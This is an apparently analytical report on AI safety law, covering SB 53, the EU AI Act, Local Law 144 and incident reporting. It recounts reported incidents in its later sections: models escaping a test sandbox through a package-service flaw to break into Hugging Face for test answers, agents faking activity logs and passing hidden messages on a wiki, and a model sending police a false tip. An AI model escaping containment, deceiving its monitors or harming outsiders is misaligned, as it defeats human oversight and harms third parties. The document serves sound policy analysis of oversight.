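A reader can count unresolved hazards without understanding the engineering. If many were still open when the company declared the work finished, as with the Nimrod, the declaration means little. The reader can also see how much space the document gives each hazard. Haddon-Cave complained of documents that treated trivial and catastrophic problems alike, and that consultants had padded to justify their invoices.

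The people who operate the system are another good source. An outsider could ask an engineer which hazard the document ranks as worst and what the team does about it. Few people at RAF Kinloss could have answered, because few knew the document existed. An independent auditor with access to staff could ask the same question at an AI company.

The document should also show that the answer could have been different. If its writers recorded in advance which test result would delay a release, a clean result is stronger evidence than if they chose the threshold afterwards. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, warned about the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a defect so that nobody has to consider a redesign, and about documents that nobody opens again. If the product has changed since approval but the safety document has not, the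 company is probably not using the document.

Near-perfect compliance figures deserve suspicion when an organization collects them itself. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Busy people forget things and emergencies interrupt routines, so a hospital that reported some failures and explained them might have been more believable.

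Once regulators publish signs like these, companies can learn to imitate them, as Krawiec warned. A consultant can add a page about staff involvement in an afternoon, but delaying a launch or redesigning a product is far more expensive, so a company is unlikely to do either just for show. A single assessment that changes nothing is weak evidence of a sham, because the product may be safe, but a long series of them is stronger evidence. If a genuine assessment led to some change 30% of the time, ten in a row would all leave the product unchanged only about 3% of the time.

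## Mandatory evaluations and published safety frameworks

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to assess a model before releasing it, but let them decide much of what the assessment involves. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary therefore helps decide how thorough its own assessment must be.

### What the laws require before release

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the statute, lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must address, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model. The company must also review the framework at least once a year.

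The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

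By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, their results, and how far outsiders took part. The law doesn't require any particular test or specify any result that would stop a release. If the framework calls for little testing, a very short summary can be complete.

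The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice, which commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In a passage quoted by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "state-of-the-art" means that the framework "goes beyond best practice".

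| Decision | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, for companies that sign the code |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the law covers | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with full duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | Those above 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows that its model poses no systemic risk |
| Which tests to run | The developer chooses | The developer chooses, but the tests must reflect the state of the art |
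| Which results count as dangerous | The developer chooses | The developer chooses, but must define measurable tiers and justify them |
| Who does the assessing | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer and, in most cases, independent evaluators |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why California left so much to AI companies. They hold much of the technical expertise, and AI changes so quickly that detailed rules could soon be useless. So the law lets them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. This works best with a developer that wants to find the evidence, because one that considers the danger imaginary has little reason to use the same expertise to design a test that could prove it wrong.

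### A dissenting developer's options

Suppose a developer thinks AI-assisted biological attacks are far-fetched and wants to spend as little as possible on complying with SB 53. It might first claim that the law doesn't apply. The thresholds for computing power and revenue leave little room for argument, although the developer counts its own operations and could stop a training run just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵. It has more room to argue about updates, because it owes a new report for an existing model only after substantially modifying it, and it explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

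Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues, describes a dispute over Google's framework, which promises new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspected that the updated mode had already been running on that model.

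A developer that accepts that the law covers it can still write a weak framework. It could address all ten topics in vague terms, saying for example that it "considers" biological risk and consults outside assessors "as appropriate". Gallagher alleges that even Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, moved toward such a framework. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance document that defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed safety policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 the company dropped that policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

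Anthropic, however, is a poor example of a dissenter. Its chief scientist explained the change by saying that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competition can lead a company to write a cautious legal document even if it takes the danger seriously.

Light testing is harder for an outsider to detect. If a developer promises in its framework to check whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it could spend an afternoon putting exam questions to the model, or it could pay biologists to work with the model for a month. Both count as tests, but the first is likely to miss more. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

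A company that sincerely thinks the rules unnecessary may have a legal advantage. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements, including those about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A sceptical company that reports that a light test found no danger probably believes it, so the state would have to argue that the belief was unreasonable.

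Publishing late is a riskier way to save effort, because anyone can compare the report's date with the release date. But a company can lawfully publish the report on the same morning it releases the model, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. It also has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could release a model under rules the public has not yet seen.

Full compliance, the remaining option, may take a dissenter little effort. In an interview reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is." He described the duty as little more than adopting a safety plan of one's choice and being honest about it. The easiest way for a dissenter to stay within the law is therefore to write a modest framework and follow it exactly,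 which would achieve full compliance in form without teaching the developer much about its model.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force longer than SB 53, and researchers have measured how employers responded. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also post the results online and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

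The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software advances 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, by a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software.

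For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making, such as a tool whose score counts for more than any other criterion. Two employers could use identical software and disagree about whether the law applies to them, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

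An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law or was not subject to it. *Null Compliance* coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but only 9% if 200 did.

A document may be missing for innocent reasons. The employer may not use such software, or may have emailed the notice to applicants. It may also have had trouble finding an auditor in a new industry, or have put the report somewhere the students did not look. But an employer may instead have commissioned an audit and hidden the result.

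Employers had a financial incentive not to publish audits. The researchers calculated that fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published audit that revealed bias could expose the employer to a much more expensive discrimination case. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and the researchers knew of none when they published. Applicants have little reason to complain about software if they don't know it rejected them.

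Nearly all the audits that employers posted reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have chosen not to post them. A regulator who read only the published audits would probably overestimate how fair the software in use is.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 auditors and other experts about the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that build the tools, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. In nine of the interviews, auditors described the 0.8 ratio as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy their clients, although the law does not mention it. These interviewees had some interest in a broader law, since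 it would bring them more customers, but their account fits the small number of published audits.

In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. His auditors found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. If all 17 were real and included the city's one, the city's review had caught only about 6% of them. The decision rule's q would be lower still, because the city would then have to impose a fine. The auditors' count is uncertain, however, because they also had to judge which employers the law covered.

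None of this work established whether the silent employers thought bias audits unnecessary, and some had probably never heard of the law. But the work does show how easily an employer that thought the audit unnecessary could avoid it without openly defying anyone.

Outsiders can more easily check whether SB 53 applies to a company than whether Local Law 144 does, because SB 53's coverage depends on computing power and revenue rather than on an employer's account of how it weighs a score. But SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, while Local Law 144 prescribed the calculation. Outsiders can usually tell that a leading AI company must have a framework, but they have more trouble telling whether the framework requires tests that could find a problem.

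### The allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. As Nolan reported, the Midas Project said that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

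OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it needed the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it was clear.

OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The company had therefore written the condition, interpreted it, and used an indirect measure to decide that its model did not meet it. Even if OpenAI was right each time, a dissenting developer could use the same freedom to avoid almost any safeguard by attaching it to a condition that nobody can measure well.

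In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53. It names four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of them it describes three tiers of increasing danger. At the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

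The Midas Project made a broader accusation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and had instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. This omission was awkward because the breakout had happened only two months earlier, in July.

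OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices align with legal requirements.

The wording of the newer framework partly supports each side. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, which supports the Midas Project's position. But it also says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out no tiers for manipulation and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

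If OpenAI assigned tiers privately, the accusation looks strong, because SB 53 requires a summary of the results of assessments made under the framework. If it assigned none, it could argue that assigning them was not yet practicable, or that the older framework's ratings served the same purpose. The argument about the older ratings is plausible for cyberattacks, which both frameworks cover, but much weaker for loss of control if the Midas Project is right that the older framework does not assess that risk.

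OpenAI had asked California for a tougher law only weeks earlier, so the missing tiers probably don't show that it thought the risk was unreal. The two overlapping frameworks may have caused confusion, or the staff who wrote the legal document may have had little involvement in the releases. The dispute also arose only because OpenAI had described its tiers in some detail.

In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into the coding model. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about a different matter, the Hugging Face breakout. The California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

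California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the same laws and does not list SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped, failed to follow its own internal policies, and lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

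Nuisance law is useful to the state when a developer has promised little, because it concerns the harm or danger the company creates rather than the contents of its framework. A dissenter could therefore satisfy SB 53 with a weak framework and still be sued if its testing endangers other people. But the state brought this case only after an attack, while required evaluations are meant to find the danger beforehand.

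### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so many of the points that companies lost were for measures at least one competitor had already promised to take.

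All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most also left major decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" instead of saying whether they would pause development. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

Low scores on the technical criteria are partly excusable because the science is young. Even combining the best risk analysis practices from all the companies would have earned only 39%. This excuse is weaker for governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. Combining the best governance practices would have earned 75%, but the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although appointing an auditor requires no advance in AI research.

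The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Different assessors might also have scored the same text differently. The frameworks date from before SB 53 took effect, so the scores cannot show whether the law has made them stronger or weaker. Even the highest-scoring company got only 34%, so a weak framework is not good evidence that the company behind it thinks the danger is imaginary.

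Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI, argues that SB 53 is right to prescribe so little, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards but thinks the companies should not write them either. Gallagher points to financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit body sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar arrangement for AI would handle dissent better, because a company that thought a test pointless could no longer define it. The company would still have some freedom in how thoroughly it ran the test, and a common standard could become outdated before anyone revised it.

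### Refusing Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice comes closer to a common standard, and signing it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in July 2025 because of how the code was drafted. The company had published its own safety framework five months earlier.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but declined the other two, on transparency and copyright. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and the copyright provisions went too far. Because xAI accepted the chapter on severe risks, it is probably not an example of a company that rejects the purpose of safety evaluations.

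Signing is weak evidence of how a company will behave later, though. In August 2025, weeks after signing, xAI published a framework under which it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That could reflect real progress, or an effort by xAI to get just under its own limit.

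Companies that do not sign the code remain bound by the Act, including its duties to evaluate their most powerful models and protect them from theft. They have to show the Commission that they meet these duties by adequate means other than the code, and they can expect more requests for information. Meta has to show this for all its duties, and xAI for those covered by the two chapters it declined to sign.

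A company that refuses to sign the code only because it objects to the drafting might be quite happy to run equally demanding tests in a form it prefers and explain them. A company that thinks the tests are pointless might refuse because officials will find an unfamiliar method harder to judge than a standard one. Their public statements could be identical, but the first company should have a serious alternative ready when the Commission asks for it.

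## Mandatory incident reporting

When a company releases a model without the required safety documents, outsiders can see that the documents are missing. Incidents are harder to notice from outside. If a regulator receives no reports from a company, the company may have had no incidents or may not have reported them. A developer that thinks incident reports are pointless can therefore neglect them with less risk of being caught than if it neglected testing.

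### When silence pays

Let r be what it costs the company to report an incident. Filling in the form is cheap, so r consists mostly of what follows, such as bad publicity, lawsuits or a delayed release. If the company keeps quiet, somebody may discover the incident anyway, with probability q. The company then bears the same cost r, plus a penalty F for concealment. With M again standing for all other motives, the company reports if

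r ≤ q(r + F) + M

Here q is the chance of discovery, whereas in the earlier decision rule it was the chance of a penalty. The formula assumes that discovery always leads to a penalty.

A company that considers only its expected costs reports an incident only if the chance of discovery, q, is at least r/(r + F), where r is the cost of reporting and F is the fine. Suppose reporting would cost $20 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the chance of discovery would have to be at least 20/21, or about 95%. In Europe, where the maximum fine for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, a chance of 20/320, or about 6%, would be enough.

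| Cost of reporting (r) | Chance of discovery needed if F is $1 million | Chance of discovery needed if F is $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 95% | 6% |
| $5 million | 83% | 1.6% |
| $1 million | 50% | 0.3% |
| $100,000 | 9% | 0.03% |

If the real chance of discovery were 20%, the company in the first row would need an M of $15.8 million to report under the Californian penalty, but it would report under the European penalty even with no other motive.

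Regulators rarely discover incidents themselves. They depend on victims who complain, researchers who notice something odd and employees who speak up. A near miss inside a laboratory has no victim and few witnesses, so regulators are probably least likely to learn of the incidents that could warn them before anyone gets hurt.

### Making a report cheaper

A company that caused an incident by breaking a rule has an additional reason to hide it, because reporting the incident would reveal the breach. In 1994, the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed how a regulator could remove this reason without weakening deterrence. If the fine for the breach is $10 million and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, a company that stays silent can expect to pay $2 million on average. If the regulator fines companies that report themselves slightly less than $2 million, reporting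 would cost the company less.

A company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to pay about $2 million, so the rule deters it as much as before. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation. The discount has to be about the right size, because if companies that came forward paid only $200,000, more of them would report, but breaking the rule would cost a tenth as much.

Leniency can lower only the part of r that the state controls, but confidentiality can lower the part that depends on journalists and customers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must publish an annual summary that combines them and leaves out names. However, the law doesn't reduce penalties for companies that report incidents, and officials may share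 reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so a nervous company would probably not count on r being small.

Confidentiality can also lower q. An outsider who learns of an incident cannot look up whether the company reported it, and so cannot expose a company that didn't. California partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

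### Events that a sceptic considers trivial

Leniency and confidentiality can encourage a company to report what it knows it should, but a company that thinks the rules are unnecessary may sincerely believe it has nothing to report. If a law requires reports of events that reveal a serious danger, a company that thinks the danger is imaginary will find very few such events.

Suppose a strange event in a laboratory is five times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not. After the event, a regulator who started at even odds would put the probability of danger at 83%, while a developer who started at 1% would put it at about 5%. They agree on what happened and how to interpret it, but the regulator is alarmed by the increase of 33 percentage points, while the developer considers the event a curiosity. If the law requires a report only when risk has "materially" increased, the developer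 can stay silent in good faith. A larger penalty may lead the developer to consult a lawyer, but it won't change the developer's estimate of the danger.

A reporting rule can instead use a mechanical trigger, a fact that someone can check without judging the danger, such as whether an air bag opened. Such triggers take the decision to report away from the dissenter, but they also bring in many trivial events and miss kinds of accident that nobody foresaw. One way to reduce the work created by trivial reports is to require only a very short form at first and let officials ask for more when something looks interesting.

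In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) would accept a wider range of reportable events where the report is light, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They also suggest that companies could send a simple notice first and a fuller account after dealing with the incident. But some of their proposed triggers still require judgement. For example, they want reports of "unexpected" information, and a developer that wants to avoid the paperwork can usually claim to have expected it.

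### Crashes of automated cars

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes that meet largely objective criteria, so a manufacturer has to file even if it considers its software blameless. The order covers crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a crash if somebody went to hospital, an air bag opened or the car hit a pedestrian. NHTSA extended this deadline to five days in 2025.

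On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time but left the dragging out of both that report and a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. It described leaders preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise's car for a collision a human driver had started, and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The case resembles that of a sceptic who has to file a report. The rule required Cruise to report but left the wording of the description to its staff,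 who were sure that the human driver was to blame and wrote about the human driver.

Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million, another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. The total was about $2.1 million, although the federal maximum for a series of related violations was well over $100 million. If an honest report would have cost Cruise $20 million, fines of that size would have justified honesty only if discovery was at least 90% likely. But the fines were a small part of Cruise's losses. California suspended its permits for driverless cars within weeks, partly because officials said it had misrepresented safety information. A company that foresaw this would have used a much larger F.

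Late reports are a less obvious problem. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That may well be true, but the case shows a weakness in the rule. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so a company that collects data slowly gets more time to report, whatever its reasons.

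### Missing results from clinical trials

US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry within a year of completing the trial. A sponsor with disappointing results has a reason to withhold them, similar to the reason a company might not report an accident. Because the deadline is set by a date and the registry already lists the trial, anyone can see when results are overdue.

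In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials and had posted them at all for 64%. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which suggests that many results were missing because sponsors lacked staff or attention, not because they wanted to hide something.

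These figures seem to contradict the reporting condition, since outsiders were almost certain to notice a missing report. But they could not see what the results were, so the sponsor avoided r even after everyone had noticed that the report was missing, and had only the penalty to fear. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had never done so when the study appeared.

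The FDA can send a sponsor a preliminary warning letter before it issues a formal notice of noncompliance. Most sponsors that received a warning then submitted their results, a better response than the low overall rate would suggest. The agency had sent only a few dozen warnings by April 2021, when it issued its first formal notice. It did not choose the recipients at random, so the same letter might have less effect on other sponsors. Letters are also likely to work best on sponsors that have forgotten their duty to report. A sponsor that thinks the duty pointless may respond to the first letter but ignore the second after learning that no fine ever follows.

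The FDA's method depends on knowing whom to write to. An AI regulator could not easily copy it, because no register shows in advance who will have an incident to report.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

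The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and found that pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead and removing the names. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or pilots with another recent violation.

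This lowers r and also gives pilots a financial reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA noticed, and would lose $20,000 from a suspension. Filing a report takes half an hour and removes an expected loss of $2,000, so the pilot will file even if they think the altitude rule is fussy and the whole system is a waste of time. This arrangement depends on M less than any other described here, and it has brought in well over a million reports.

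A pilot who files only for protection may write as little as possible, but NASA's analysts can phone for more detail before they remove the name. Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI, since only a few companies could have written a report about a leading model escaping from a test. NASA's system is also voluntary, so it cannot show how many incidents pilots don't report. It protects individuals who made honest mistakes, so a developer that wanted the same protection for a badly secured test would have to show that the failure was an accident. This might be difficult for a company that had dismissed the danger for years.

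### California's definition

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report any of four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Kind of incident | What must also be true |
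|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them without permission | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

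The first three are fairly mechanical, but they apply only after somebody has been hurt, when the authorities would probably know anyway. Only the fourth can produce an early warning, and it depends on the judgement a dissenter is least likely to make. Having to explain on the reporting form why the incident qualifies adds to the difficulty, because a developer that has always called catastrophic risk far-fetched would have to tell the state how its own model had increased that risk.

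The $1 million penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a sufficiently powerful model has the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty for ignoring it, so F is zero.

Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries could reveal problems that no incident report covers. But the requirement applies only to assessments a company makes, and Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty can encourage companies to assess less, or less rigorously, if the law sets no minimum.

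### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The first serious trial of these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the filters that normally prevent them. It confined the models to an environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

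Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own test. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. By then q was high, because the victim was a technology company that had already published an account of the attack and had good reason to keep investigating. OpenAI's openness is therefore weaker evidence of a strong M than it would have been if nobody else had noticed the attack.

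OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report any of this. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena, who went through its conditions in the same month, thought that the models had arguably deceived OpenAI but that it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet.

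State officials reached the same conclusion about the law. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported after an investigation that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring, so the fourth definition fits the incident better than it seemed to in July. Whether the incident meets the condition about catastrophic risk is still debatable.

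OpenAI takes such risks seriously enough to publish tiers for them, and it later asked California to widen the law. If the rule did not clearly require OpenAI to file a report after roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on another company, a developer that thinks the whole subject is science fiction could very easily conclude that it did not have to file one either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law's high threshold makes compliance hard to check, because the state receives no reports from a company that ignores the law or from one that has nothing reportable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

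### How Europe found out

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had just disclosed intrusions by its own models, had both informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo, 2026, Reuters). Both accounts can be true, because the Commission enforces the AI Act and does not have to pass every warning to members of Parliament.

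The companies may have told the Commission out of goodwill or caution rather than because the law required it. The AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible. A company that thinks the rule unnecessary could use the same exemption to avoid reporting incidents involving its most capable models until they went on sale.

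A second incident exposed a different gap in the reporting rules. For two months in the spring, OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another on a disused German wiki, filling it with about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. The code of practice that OpenAI signed gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the agents' takeover of a wiki does not fit cleanly into either category. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before they said anything.

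OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was "undue". He added that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do next. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, which gives it some power to punish omissions like Cruise's.

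On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Such a scheme can reveal incidents that no law covers, but a company that saw no point in reporting would not set one up.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

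On 28 September, Anthropic discovered that its Claude AI had submitted a false tip to the police 72 days earlier. It told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The police had not known about the tip because their website had marked it as spam. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them.

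Anthropic could therefore have said nothing with almost no chance of discovery, which makes its disclosure better evidence of a positive M than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It probably also had little to lose by reporting, as no detective had acted on the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the incident's category, along with several others, as having had "minimal real-world impact". The police department wrote of victims and grieving families. If a company that chose to disclose the event could rate it so differently from the people it affected, a company that wanted to avoid reporting could easily call it trivial.

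SB 53 would not have required a report, since the tip injured nobody and did not involve deceiving Anthropic. Even if the law had covered it, Anthropic would have met the deadline, because it took nine days and the law allows 15 from when the developer discovers the incident. Nearly all the delay came earlier, when nobody had read the record of what the model had done. As with Tesla's crash data, such a deadline gives more time to a company that rarely looks for incidents. A dissenting developer expects to find nothing, so it has little reason to read its test logs. A rule that required it to search them within 30 days of each test could have uncovered the Philadelphia tip by mid-August.

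## Checking what companies report

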